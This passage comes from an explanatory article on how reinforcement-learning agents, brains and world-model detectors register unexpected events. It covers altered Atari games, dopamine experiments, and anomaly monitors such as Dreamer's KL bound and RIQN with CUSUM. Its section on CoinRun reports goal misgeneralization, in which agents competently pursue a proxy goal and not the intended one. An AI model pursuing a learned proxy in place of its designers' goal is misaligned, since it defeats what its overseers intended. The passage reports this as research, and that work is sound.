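| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Boxing: player's figure is red | 92 | −2 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
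| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 | 4 | 8.4 | 10.3 |

Other model-free agents had similar trouble, though not in every game. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. People's score rose from 17.7 to 35.8 in this variation, but the score of C51, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, fell from 32 to 0. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, went from 33 to 35, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

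The comparison favours people in one respect, because they could learn during their 15 minutes on the variation. The agents in the 2025 tests could not adapt, because their weights stayed fixed. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), reports that agents can learn the altered games if they train on them. The reasons the fixed policies worked so badly differ from game to game.

In Pong, the opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball. Agents learn to read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which works until the paddle stops moving. The agents still have the same goal, but they rely on a cue that no longer tracks the ball.

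In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach a joey at the top of the screen and also earns points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues find that agents prioritize fighting over reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys takes away those points, which explains part of the drop in score, but it also makes the climb safe, and DQN still scores almost nothing. It seems more likely that DQN learned a different goal than that it failed to cope with the new conditions.

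In Boxing, the problem seems to be visual. When the player's figure turned red, the score of a PPO agent trained on raw pixels fell from 99 to −1, while the score of a PPO agent whose input images marked the objects fell only from 94 to 80.

In all three games, the frozen policy did not compute any measure of how unusual the game had become. The study did not include agents that plan with a world model, so it can't show whether a world model would have helped. Other researchers have tested detectors on altered Atari games.

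An agent can also cope with a change without registering it. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained model-free agents on lists of objects and their positions. Agents that received positions on the screen lost 30% of their score on HackAtari variations, while the same kind of agent lost only 4% when it received positions relative to the player's figure.

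They also shifted the whole picture while keeping the objects in the same arrangement. The agent with screen positions lost 50% of its score, and the agent with relative positions lost about 1%. An agent trained on pixels lost only 7% on this selection of HackAtari variations but 88% when the picture shifted. The agent with relative positions receives identical inputs before and after the shift, so it cannot detect the shift and does not need to. But choosing inputs this way only works for changes that the designers have anticipated, and *JAXtari* (2026) still describes failure under small changes as a central challenge for reinforcement learning.

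### The coin that moved

In some tests, a frozen agent keeps all its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Their main example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training with PPO, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin.

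The number of coins an agent collects can be a misleading measure of whether it is aiming for them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, mostly because the coin happened to be in its way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent's higher rate may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate rose sharply near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A coin in the wrong place therefore could not have caused a reward prediction error just by appearing on the screen.

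If the agent had still been computing errors, one would have come later, at the end wall, where the critic predicted a reward and none arrived. In another test, the researchers made that wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent was past it. With learning switched on, that fall would have produced a negative error. The frozen policy did not use the critic, so the agent kept running to the right.

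More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Designers can also choose training levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds this more robust than varying the levels at random, though it does not always work. These methods make the agent more likely to learn the intended goal, but none enables it to recognise that a level is unlike those it trained on.

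An agent can also behave consistently in unfamiliar surroundings, so an observer may not get the warning that erratic behaviour might have given. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. They then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, including some with colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs. The agents had consistent preferences between objects even though they had never had to choose between them in training.

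Most of these agents had trained on one goal and then on another. In the test mazes, they still favoured features of the first goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. Retraining a network after a change may therefore correct its behaviour in the situations it trains on, but its old preferences may reappear in others.

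## Do animals and people have a surprise signal separate from reward?

Psychologists argued about what animals learn from experience long before Q-learning existed. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman believed that animals also form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings and use it to plan. On Thorndike's account, an animal, like a Q-learner, needs to remember only which actions have led to reward. If Tolman was right, it also knows where each action leads, so an event that contradicts its map could surprise it even when no reward is involved.

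### Learning a maze without a reward

In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats get to know a maze, then introduced a reward at one location to see whether the rats could use what they knew of the layout to reach it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* lists Tolman's work among the findings that animals can learn without direct reinforcement. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the animal's behaviour doesn't reveal it until there is a reason to use it.

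A Q-learner whose table starts at zero cannot learn from exploring a maze without rewards. Its prediction errors are all 0, so the table is unchanged after 100 walks. When food appears, the agent has to learn from scratch, and the food's value spreads back through the table one state per visit. A learner that counts transitions would have recorded which place leads to which during the same 100 walks. After finding the food once, it could work out a route from anywhere it had been.

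The argument assumes that the walks without food carried no other reward, which is hard to guarantee with rats. A rat might find exploring pleasant, or be relieved when someone lifts it out of the maze. A Q-learner that received a small reward for reaching the exit would learn the way there. If food later appeared at the exit, the Q-learner would seem to have learned the maze without a reward. Researchers can control experiments with people more closely, because they can tell participants which moves to make.

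### Eighty trials for nothing

Gläscher and colleagues adapted Tolman's design for people in a brain scanner. In the first session, participants completed 80 unrewarded trials in a tree of images, with every move prescribed. Each trial began with the same image, went on to one of two middle images and finished at one of three end images. During a break, the researchers told participants that the end images would now pay 0, 10 and 25 cents, and let them practise with these payoffs in a simple choice task. Participants then chose their own moves for another 80 trials and earned money.

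The first free choice is the most informative because nobody had yet earned anything in the tree, so a learner that relied on past rewards would have had no reason to prefer either button. To do better than chance, participants had to combine what they had seen in the first session with what they had heard in the break. Of the 18 participants, 13 chose the better button. If everyone had guessed, 13 or more would have been right about 4.8% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. The researchers had also excluded two people whose total earnings were no better than random play, which may have slightly biased the count.

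Stronger evidence comes from the order of the unrewarded trials, which differed from person to person. A learner that gives more weight to recent trials would finish the session with beliefs that depend on that order. Gläscher and colleagues fitted their learning model to each person's later choices using the order that person had seen, then using 1,000 shuffled versions. The model fit the choices better with the real order than with 99.6% of the shuffled ones. Participants had therefore learned something from the particular transitions they saw, while no transition was being rewarded.

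The researchers compared two kinds of learner. The model-free one was SARSA, which is closely related to Q-learning but uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest value available. All its values start at zero and the first session involves no money, so every reward prediction error in that session is zero. Different starting values would not help much. If every action started at 5, the learner would get negative errors at the end images until the values fell to zero, but these errors would reflect only the lack of money.

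The model-based learner first gives each of the two middle images a probability of 0.5. After every transition, it raises the probability of the image that appeared by a fraction of the state prediction error. The fraction that best fitted participants' choices was 0.21. If the common image appears on the first trial, the error is 0.5 and the image's probability rises to 0.605. If it appears again, the error is 0.395 and the probability rises to 0.69. If the rare image then appears, the error is 0.69 and the common image's probability falls to 0.54. These errors don't depend on what any image is worth.

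### Two errors in different parts of the brain

The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Activity rose with the state prediction error in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, and in the posterior intraparietal sulcus, a groove nearer the back. Activity rose with the reward prediction error in the ventral striatum, deep inside the brain. The researchers found no sign of the state prediction error there, even when they lowered the threshold for counting an effect.

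The state prediction error signal was already present in the unrewarded session, in the prefrontal cortex on both sides and in the right parietal region. The reward prediction error was zero throughout that session, so it could not have produced the signal. People with a stronger signal in the right parietal region tended to make better choices at the start of the second session, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlations for the prefrontal regions were weaker and not statistically significant.

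The scanner might have picked up attention drawn by unexpected images instead of an error used for learning. Gläscher and colleagues reasoned that unexpected money should attract at least as much attention as an unexpected picture, so they checked whether the size of the reward prediction error, ignoring its sign, could explain the same activity. The state prediction error explained it better, clearly in the parietal region and less securely in the prefrontal one. They accept that their design cannot rule out attention completely. This matters less for the question of whether people notice unrewarded events, because an attention signal that responds to improbable images also depends on having some expectation about images.

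A weighted mixture of the two learners best described participants' choices. The model-based share started at about 63% and halved roughly every eight trials, leaving about 7% by trial 25. Over the whole second session, SARSA alone fitted the choices better than the model-based learner alone, but the state prediction error signal was still present. So people still seem to have registered improbable images as their choices became more like a model-free learner's. An artificial agent could similarly use Q-values to choose its actions and a separate predictor to register surprise.

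### Two drops of juice

In Gläscher and colleagues' second session, the two errors often occurred together, because an unexpected image could also be worth more or less than the expected one. Grohn, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple systems in macaques for tracking prediction errors*, designed rewards to separate the two errors. Six macaques saw a blue rectangle appear on the left or right of a screen. Touching the sensor on the same side earned them one, two or three drops of juice.

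In the stable sessions, one drop and three drops each came on 45% of rewarded trials, and two drops on only 10%. The average was two drops, so the rarest reward was also equal to the average, as with the machine that usually pays 0 or 20 and one day pays 10. In other sessions the average changed halfway through, from 1.5 drops to 2.5 or the reverse, so the monkeys had something to learn. The table shows the errors and surprisals for a learner that knows the current average and frequencies.

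| Session | Drops | Frequency | Reward prediction error | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 | 45% | −1 | 0.8 |
| Stable | 2 | 10% | 0 | 2.3 |
| Stable | 3 | 45% | +1 | 0.8 |
| Changing, richer half | 1 | 20% | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| Changing, richer half | 2 | 10% | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Changing, richer half | 3 | 70% | +0.5 | 0.4 |

The rectangle's position was another source of surprise. The rectangle usually stayed on one side for 11 to 19 trials before switching, but it occasionally appeared on the other side. The amount of juice did not depend on the side, so an unexpected position carried no information about reward.

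Different kinds of surprise were associated with activity in different brain areas. Activity around the midbrain's dopamine neurons and in the ventrolateral striatum tracked the reward prediction error, and Grohn and colleagues found no effect of rare rewards or unexpected positions there. Unexpected positions raised activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex and, in an exploratory analysis, in the intraparietal sulcus. Gläscher and colleagues' results also included both areas. The lateral prefrontal region was more active after one or three drops than after two, so it seems to respond to unusually large or small rewards as well as to unexpected positions.

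Two-drop rewards raised activity in the posterior lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, and in a part of the striatum further forward and to the side, but only in the changing sessions. Grohn and colleagues suggest that monkeys keep track of how often each reward occurs only when there is something to learn from it.

This makes the evidence less direct than the experiment was designed to provide. In the stable sessions, where two drops gave an error of exactly 0 on average, the researchers detected no response to the rarity of two drops. They did detect one in the changing sessions, but there two drops differed from the current average by half a drop. That difference probably does not explain the response, because it was positive in one half of a session and negative in the other, and it was no larger in size than the error for the most common reward. The analysis also included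 the reward prediction error separately. Still, the misplaced rectangle is the cleaner example of a brain responding to an event that did not affect reward.

The monkeys also responded more slowly when the rectangle appeared on the unexpected side, and they lapsed more often, meaning that they touched the wrong sensor or responded far too early or late. Rare rewards had no significant overall effect on lapses (p = 0.950). In five of the six monkeys, lapses after a rare reward were more common in the changing sessions than in the stable ones, but the sixth showed the opposite. The monkeys had little use for the information in this task, since the correct response was always to touch the sensor beside the rectangle. Surprise might matter more in a task where the rules change, as when Xu and colleagues swapped two familiar states.

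### What does dopamine signal?

The brain's best-known learning signal is a reward prediction error carried by midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques behaved much like the error in temporal-difference learning. The neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived, less when an expected one failed to come, and at their usual rate when a reward was fully predicted. If dopamine neurons signal nothing else, they miss the same events as Q-learning's error does.

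Schultz (2013) defends a similar position in *Updating dopamine reward signals*. He finds that reward is the main cause of dopamine responses and that punishment and salience (how much a stimulus stands out) have only limited effects in properly controlled experiments. The macaque midbrain results fit this view, although Grohn and colleagues point out that the region is small and hard to image, so they may have missed a response to the rectangle.

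Some findings that seem to conflict with a reward-only signal can be reconciled with it. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons in rats respond to cues that have never come with a reward but whose value the rat can infer from other things it has learned. This response could still be a reward prediction error if another system with a model supplies the expected value. Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in size, and several groups explain this by proposing that different neurons track separate values for different features of a reward.

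In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum while 14 rats experienced pairs of neutral cues. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D, with no food involved. At first all four cues produced similar bursts of dopamine. The bursts shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine only marked novelty, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict.

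Two more groups of rats helped rule out simpler explanations. With five rats, the researchers reversed the order of each pair. Responses to B and D returned at once when these cues came first, although the rats had already heard or seen them many times. With six other rats, the researchers swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine release after the second cue rose, although only the pairings were new. Every cue was familiar, none had ever come with food, and B and D still came second.

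The swap closely resembles the mail robot's east door opening onto the courtyard, because in both, two familiar outcomes of equal value change places. The evidence for the effect is modest, because it comes from six rats and the comparison only just passes the 5% threshold (p = 0.047). The response was slower than the others in the experiment. Costa and colleagues measured it from one to three seconds after the cue began, and speculate that the rats needed time to work out that it was the wrong cue.

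Costa and colleagues argue against one reward-only explanation, that new cues have some value of their own because they might carry useful information. If that were so, dopamine responses to A and C should have grown during training, as responses do to a cue that predicts food, but they shrank. A value bonus for unfamiliar cues also cannot explain the response to the swap, because both cues were familiar. The bonus would have to apply to unfamiliar pairings, and an animal can recognise those only if it remembers which cue usually follows which.

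Dopamine release at the same recording sites also showed ordinary reward prediction errors. When the researchers later paired cue B with food pellets, the response to the pellets fell over the sessions and the response to the cue rose. In a final test without food, control rats went to the food port more for A than for C, which shows they had linked A to food through B. Their dopamine responses to A and C were nevertheless similar, whereas a signal of inferred value should have been larger for A. Costa and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including differences between how dopamine neurons fire and how much dopamine they release.

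### One signal with many parts, or two signals

Akam and Walton (2021), in *What is dopamine doing in model-based reinforcement learning?*, ask why experiments link dopamine to model-based learning if dopamine carries the error that trains a model-free learner. For example, Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, raised people's dopamine levels and found that their choices became more model-based. This result shows that dopamine affects how people choose, but not which errors it signals.

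Akam and Walton examine two explanations. One is that dopamine trains a successor representation, which lies between a Q-table and a full model. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less. If $M(s,a,j)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $j$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, there is a separate error for every $j$:

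$$\delta_j = \mathbf{1}[s'=j] + \gamma M(s',a',j) - M(s,a,j)$$

The first term is 1 if the agent has just arrived in $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the next action. The formula has the same form as the reward prediction error, with visits to $j$ in place of rewards.

For the mail robot's east door, the learned values of $M$ are 1 for the corridor, 0 for the courtyard and 0.9 for the office. If the door opens onto the courtyard, the errors are −1 for the corridor, +1 for the courtyard and 0 for the office. Multiplying each error by the reward for entering that place (0, 0 and 10) and adding the results gives 0, which is Q-learning's error. The successor representation therefore registers the unexpected transition, and that information is lost only when the agent weights the errors by reward and adds them.

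Adding up the errors without weighting them by reward would also give −1 + 1 + 0 = 0. To use this method, a brain would have to keep the errors separate, perhaps in different neurons, or respond more strongly to increases than to decreases. *Model-based predictions for dopamine* (Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues, 2017) reviews findings suggesting that dopamine errors reflect several dimensions of an outcome, not just its value.

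Akam and Walton's other explanation is that dopamine carries the usual reward prediction error plus a separate, general response to surprise. That response would indicate to the rest of the brain only that something unexpected had happened, whereas a successor-representation error would indicate which state had appeared and which had failed to appear. Costa and colleagues measured the combined dopamine release from many nerve endings, so a rise after swapped cues fits either account.

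The dispute is still open. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a 2026 review that Costa co-wrote, predicts that researchers will either improve the temporal-difference account considerably or abandon it. The review also suggests that the simple account has lasted so long because dopamine mostly behaves as a temporal-difference learner's error would in tasks that such a learner can solve. The differences appear in tasks that require more than the learner can do.

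### From brains to algorithms

The brain learns from reward prediction errors and notices strange events, but this does not imply that a Q-learner can do both, however the dispute over dopamine is resolved. If dopamine signals only reward errors, other parts of the brain must produce the responses to unexpected images and positions, and they need expectations about images and positions to do so. If dopamine also signals sensory errors, it carries more information than the error in Q-learning. Either way, the animal has stored information about what usually follows what, which a Q-table does not contain.

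The fact that brains have a state prediction error also does not show that artificial agents need one. A brain might use the error only to correct its transition probabilities, and never to signal an unexpected event. If every important change an agent meets affects its reward, an engineer might reasonably leave the error out. Whether an agent can detect an event without predicting states depends on what information its algorithm keeps, which we cannot learn from brain scans.

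The scans also don't show which measure of surprise an engineer should use. The state prediction error and surprisal rank events in the same order, so activity that rises with one will usually rise with the other. Gläscher and colleagues grouped trials into low, medium and high state prediction errors, and grouping them by surprisal would have produced the same groups. The designer of an artificial detector, however, must choose a specific formula and a threshold for the alarm.

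## How does a learned model let an agent detect the unexpected?

An artificial agent can calculate surprise once it has a record of what usually follows each action. The simplest record is a table of counts. Suppose the mail robot has tried to "go on" from the corridor 196 times. It reached the office 179 times and stayed in the corridor the other 17 because someone was standing in the way. As before, it adds one imaginary visit to the count for each of the four places, which brings the total to 200.

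| Where the robot ends up | Times seen | Estimated probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 179 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Still in the corridor | 17 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| Mail room | 0 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| Courtyard | 0 | 0.005 | 5.30 |

The common transition, to the office, has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. A jump from the corridor to the courtyard would have a surprisal of −ln 0.005, or 5.30 nats. If the estimates are right, the surprisal of an ordinary attempt averages 0.36 nats.

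Like a Q-table, a table of counts is impractical for camera images. Two images are almost never identical, so every new one would look equally improbable. The agent needs a model that treats similar images alike.

### How Dreamer predicts images

Dreamer is a family of model-based agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. A Dreamer agent learns a world model and trains its policy largely on experience that the model simulates. The model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code, rather than predicting the next image pixel by pixel. In DreamerV2, the code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

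The recurrent state-space model makes the predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as the workhorse of modern world-model reinforcement learning. The model keeps a running summary of the past, $h_t$, which it updates at every step from the previous summary, the previous code and the last action. It uses $h_t$ alone to predict the probability of each value of the next code, $z_t$. This prediction is the prior, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. When the image $x_t$ arrives, another network uses it and $h_t$ to produce a corrected distribution, the posterior $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.

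The size of the correction measures surprise:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[p(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\bigr] = \sum_{z} p(z \mid h_t,x_t)\,\ln\frac{p(z \mid h_t,x_t)}{p(z \mid h_t)}$$

Suppose the code only had to represent which room the robot is in, and the prior gave the corridor a probability of 0.99 and the courtyard 0.01. If the image shows the courtyard beyond doubt, the posterior gives the courtyard a probability of 1 and the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. This equals the surprisal that a table of counts would give. If the image is blurred and the posterior stays closer to the prior, the divergence is smaller.

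The divergence is a form of Bayesian surprise, but unlike the version defined earlier, it concerns the agent's beliefs about its present situation rather than about how the world works. It also takes the new and old beliefs in the opposite order.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that training reduces this same divergence, so the prior comes to approximate the posterior. The model also learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. After training, the divergence should be small wherever the world behaves as it did in training, so a large value suggests that something has changed.

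### Turning errors into an alarm

The simplest rule for deciding when a prediction error is large enough to matter is a fixed threshold. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that the prediction errors of a fully trained DreamerV3 model stay largely flat over time, so a fixed threshold was enough to detect abnormal situations.

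Errors are not always so steady. In the robot's corridor, a threshold of 5 nats would catch a jump to the courtyard but miss every blocked attempt, even if the corridor stayed blocked all day. A threshold of 2 nats would catch the first blocked attempt but also flag 9% of ordinary attempts.

A monitor can reduce such false alarms by allowing for how predictable each situation is. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a robot monitor that divides each error by the spread the world model predicted, so an error counts for less when that spread is wide. It then averages the errors over a short window and compares the result with those from normal reference runs.

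Another way is to add up evidence over time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises earlier detectors for judging each step's score on its own and ignoring the history of scores. A standard remedy is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give its one-sided form as

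$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error, $\nu$ is its normal average and $k$ is a small allowance for chance. The total $g_t$ grows while errors are larger than normal and shrinks otherwise, but never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

For the corridor, $\nu$ is 0.36. With an allowance of 0.5, each successful attempt changes the total by 0.11 − 0.86 = −0.75, and each blocked attempt by 2.41 − 0.86 = +1.55. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the office staff have started holding meetings in the corridor.

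| Attempt | Result | Surprisal | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blocked | 2.41 | +1.55 | 1.55 |
| 2 | blocked | 2.41 | +1.55 | 3.10 |
| 3 | reaches office | 0.11 | −0.75 | 2.35 |
| 4 | blocked | 2.41 | +1.55 | 3.90 |
| 5 | blocked | 2.41 | +1.55 | 5.45 |

The alarm goes off on the fifth attempt, although none of the five events was unusual by itself. False alarms are rare because ordinary blockages can set it off only if at least four fall close together, and the chance that any given four attempts in a row are all blocked is about 1 in 15,000.

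The same test would miss a single jump to the courtyard. The jump adds 5.30 − 0.86 = 4.44 to the total, just short of what is needed to raise an alarm, and a few successful attempts then bring the total back to zero. Mittag and colleagues describe CUSUM as best suited to sustained shifts. A lower threshold would catch the jump but would also cause more false alarms, so a designer who wants to detect both single jumps and sustained shifts might run a single-step threshold alongside CUSUM.

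### A broomstick and a quadcopter

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested how well Dreamer's errors reveal changes in robots. Developers usually discard the world model after training and keep only the policy. Domberg and Schildbach kept a DreamerV3 model running alongside the policy. At every step it predicted the next 16 observations, and once those steps had passed they computed the average error:

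$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \lvert \hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i} \rvert$$

Averaging smooths out noise, but it also weakens the first sign of a change, because the first odd observation makes up only a sixteenth of the score.

In one simulation, a walking figure performed normally for 500 steps with a smoothed error of 2 or less. The researchers then increased gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept falling when it tried to get up, and the error rose with each fall.

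In another experiment, a robot arm held a ball at a target position. At step 480 the researchers tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint, so the same command turned the joint further than before. The error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, with the largest discrepancy in the elbow's speed. But the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the arm was picking up the ball and working normally. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the elbow fault would therefore also have raised a false alarm during the pick-up.

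They also flew a real 600-gram quadcopter around a square and hit it with a broomstick. The error showed a clear peak and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had regained its balance. The error in predicted reward fell slightly at the same moment. In the simulated version of the test it rose slightly. The reward depended on progress towards the next waypoint, so the effect of a blow on the reward error depended on where the quadcopter was. This is a physical example of an event that a model of observations registers clearly and a reward signal hardly at all. (The reward error here comes from the world model's own reward predictions, so it is not quite the error that Q-learning uses.)

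Domberg and Schildbach illustrate their results with individual runs and do not report detection delays or false alarm rates. They could not distinguish some changes from noise in the average error, although these changes were often still visible in individual variables.

### A predictor that watches a model-free policy

Dreamer uses its world model to train its policy, but a detector can work with a policy trained without one. The detector needs only the observations, and perhaps the actions, that the policy produces. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) trained predictors to monitor model-free policies. Some of the policies were trained with IQN, a relative of DQN that learns a distribution of returns, and the others with TD3, an actor-critic method.

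The main detector, a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), learns from normal runs to predict the distribution of each sensor reading from earlier readings. Five separately trained models each draw eight predictions, and the detector's error is the average distance between these 40 predictions and the actual readings. A cumulative sum test (CUSUM) then uses the errors to trigger an alarm.

Danesh and Fern tested RIQN in seven simulated environments, including a lunar lander and several walking robots. They introduced eight kinds of change at random times, such as wind, stronger gravity, a drifting sensor or a weaker motor. They avoided changes that made the policy fail at once, because an alarm is most useful before a crash. RIQN took an average of 2.6 to 6.7 steps to raise the alarm with wind or altered physics, and 3.4 to 7.3 steps with faulty sensors.

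These delays are less impressive given the false alarm rates, which ranged from 7% to 17% of normal steps. A detector that went off at random on 10% of steps would also raise an alarm within about ten steps on average. Danesh and Fern consider these rates too high for practical use and want to reduce them by orders of magnitude.

Gläscher and colleagues' results suggested this division of labour, in which one system chooses actions and another detects surprising events. It lets engineers keep a model-free policy that works well and add surprise detection afterwards. The combined system does contain a world model, and the policy itself is no better at detecting the change.

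### A threshold that the model sets for itself

Someone has to choose RIQN's CUSUM settings, and good settings differ greatly between environments. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) object that choosing them requires some idea of how large the errors from a future change will be, which designers don't have if the change is unforeseen. Their alternative, the KL bound, needs no tuned threshold. It compares several divergences that a Dreamer model can compute at each step. They designed it to detect lasting changes, not single odd events.

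The method asks the model for its distribution over the code $z_t$ four times, with different information each time. The full estimate, $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, uses both the history and the image. The others use only the history, only the image, or neither. To leave out the history, the researchers replace $h_t$ with an empty one, $h_0$. The model treats the situation as normal as long as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\|p(z_t|h_t)] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\|p(z_t|h_0)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\|p(z_t|h_0,x_t)]$$

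The left side is Dreamer's usual surprise. The right side looks complicated, but the full estimate appears in the same way in both of its terms and cancels out when they are written as sums. What remains is

$$\sum_z p(z \mid h_t,x_t)\,\ln\frac{p(z \mid h_0,x_t)}{p(z \mid h_0)}$$

This is how much the image alone improves on a blind guess, measured against the full estimate. The alarm therefore goes off when the error of the prediction from history is larger than that improvement.

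Suppose the mail robot's code again represents only the room. A blind guess gives each of the four rooms a probability of 0.25, and the full estimate gives the correct room a probability of 1. Each divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the partial estimate gave to the correct room.

| Situation | From history alone | From image alone | Left side | Right side | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
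| East door leads to corridor, as usual | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.28 | no |
| East door leads to courtyard | 0.01 | 0.9 | 4.61 | 1.28 | yes |
| Corridor, but the camera has fogged up | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.92 | yes |

In the courtyard, the history led the model to a very wrong prediction, so the left side exceeds the right. In the fogged corridor, the history predicted the room correctly, but the image alone is more misleading than a blind guess, which makes the right side negative. The left side is a divergence and can never be negative, so the alarm goes off however small the surprise is.

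The figure of 1.28 came from the model's own estimates, so no one had to choose it, and the model recalculates it for each image. Training also tends to make the inequality hold in familiar conditions, because it pushes the left side towards zero while the image remains informative. Early in training, before the model can predict much, it flags everything as new.

The rule still makes assumptions, even though it has no tuned threshold. In the simplified example, it raises an alarm whenever the history gave the correct room a probability below about 28%. It would therefore raise one at every ordinary blockage in the corridor, which has a probability of 9%. Zollicoffer and colleagues also acknowledge that Kullback–Leibler divergences don't behave like distances, so the inequality can fail for reasons other than a change. They present the inequality as a useful approximation and rely on experiments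 to show that it works.

### The KL bound against RIQN

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents on unaltered environments, then ran them without further learning on altered ones, recording 300 episodes for each change. They tested the agents on four Atari games (some altered with HackAtari), a small grid world called MiniGrid, and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite, which the agents saw as images. They trained RIQN on a million normal steps and tuned its settings for each environment.

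The table gives the average detection delay in steps for some of the changes.

| Environment and change | KL bound | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Freeway: cars stop moving | 0.01 or less | 0.5 |
| Atari Kangaroo: no monkeys | 0.96 | 93.1 |
| Atari Boxing: one of the player's arms disabled | 52.6 | 347.5 |
| MiniGrid: agent teleported before it acts | 0.01 or less | 6.29 |
| MiniGrid: lava around the goal | 0.11 | 0.01 or less |
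| Control, walker: slightly longer thighs | 0.01 or less | 8.11 |
| Control, cartpole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 6.20 |
| Control, cartpole: mild noise | 24.1 | 3.67 |
| Control, cartpole: greater damping | 25.0 | 1.66 |
| Control, quadruped: greater damping | 112.9 | 103.0 |

The KL bound was faster at detecting all 12 changes to Atari games. Frozen model-free agents failed on the altered Freeway and Kangaroo, but a Dreamer model running alongside them could apparently have raised an alarm within about a step.

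The false alarm rates differed even more. The KL bound gave a false alarm in at most 1% of the normal cases in every environment. RIQN's rate was between 17% and 43% on the four Atari games and 52% in MiniGrid. On the Control tasks it averaged 27.5% and reached 68% for cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

RIQN was faster on 12 of the 24 changes to Control tasks, including all four with mild noise. Its false alarms explain only part of this. A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen abnormal step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, whatever the alarm threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For cartpole with greater damping, RIQN's AUC was only 0.52, so its alarms were probably quick because they went off so often. But in two other tests, RIQN's errors separated the changed world from the normal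 one better than the KL bound did, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.799 for the heavier pole and at least 0.99 against 0.853 for mild noise.

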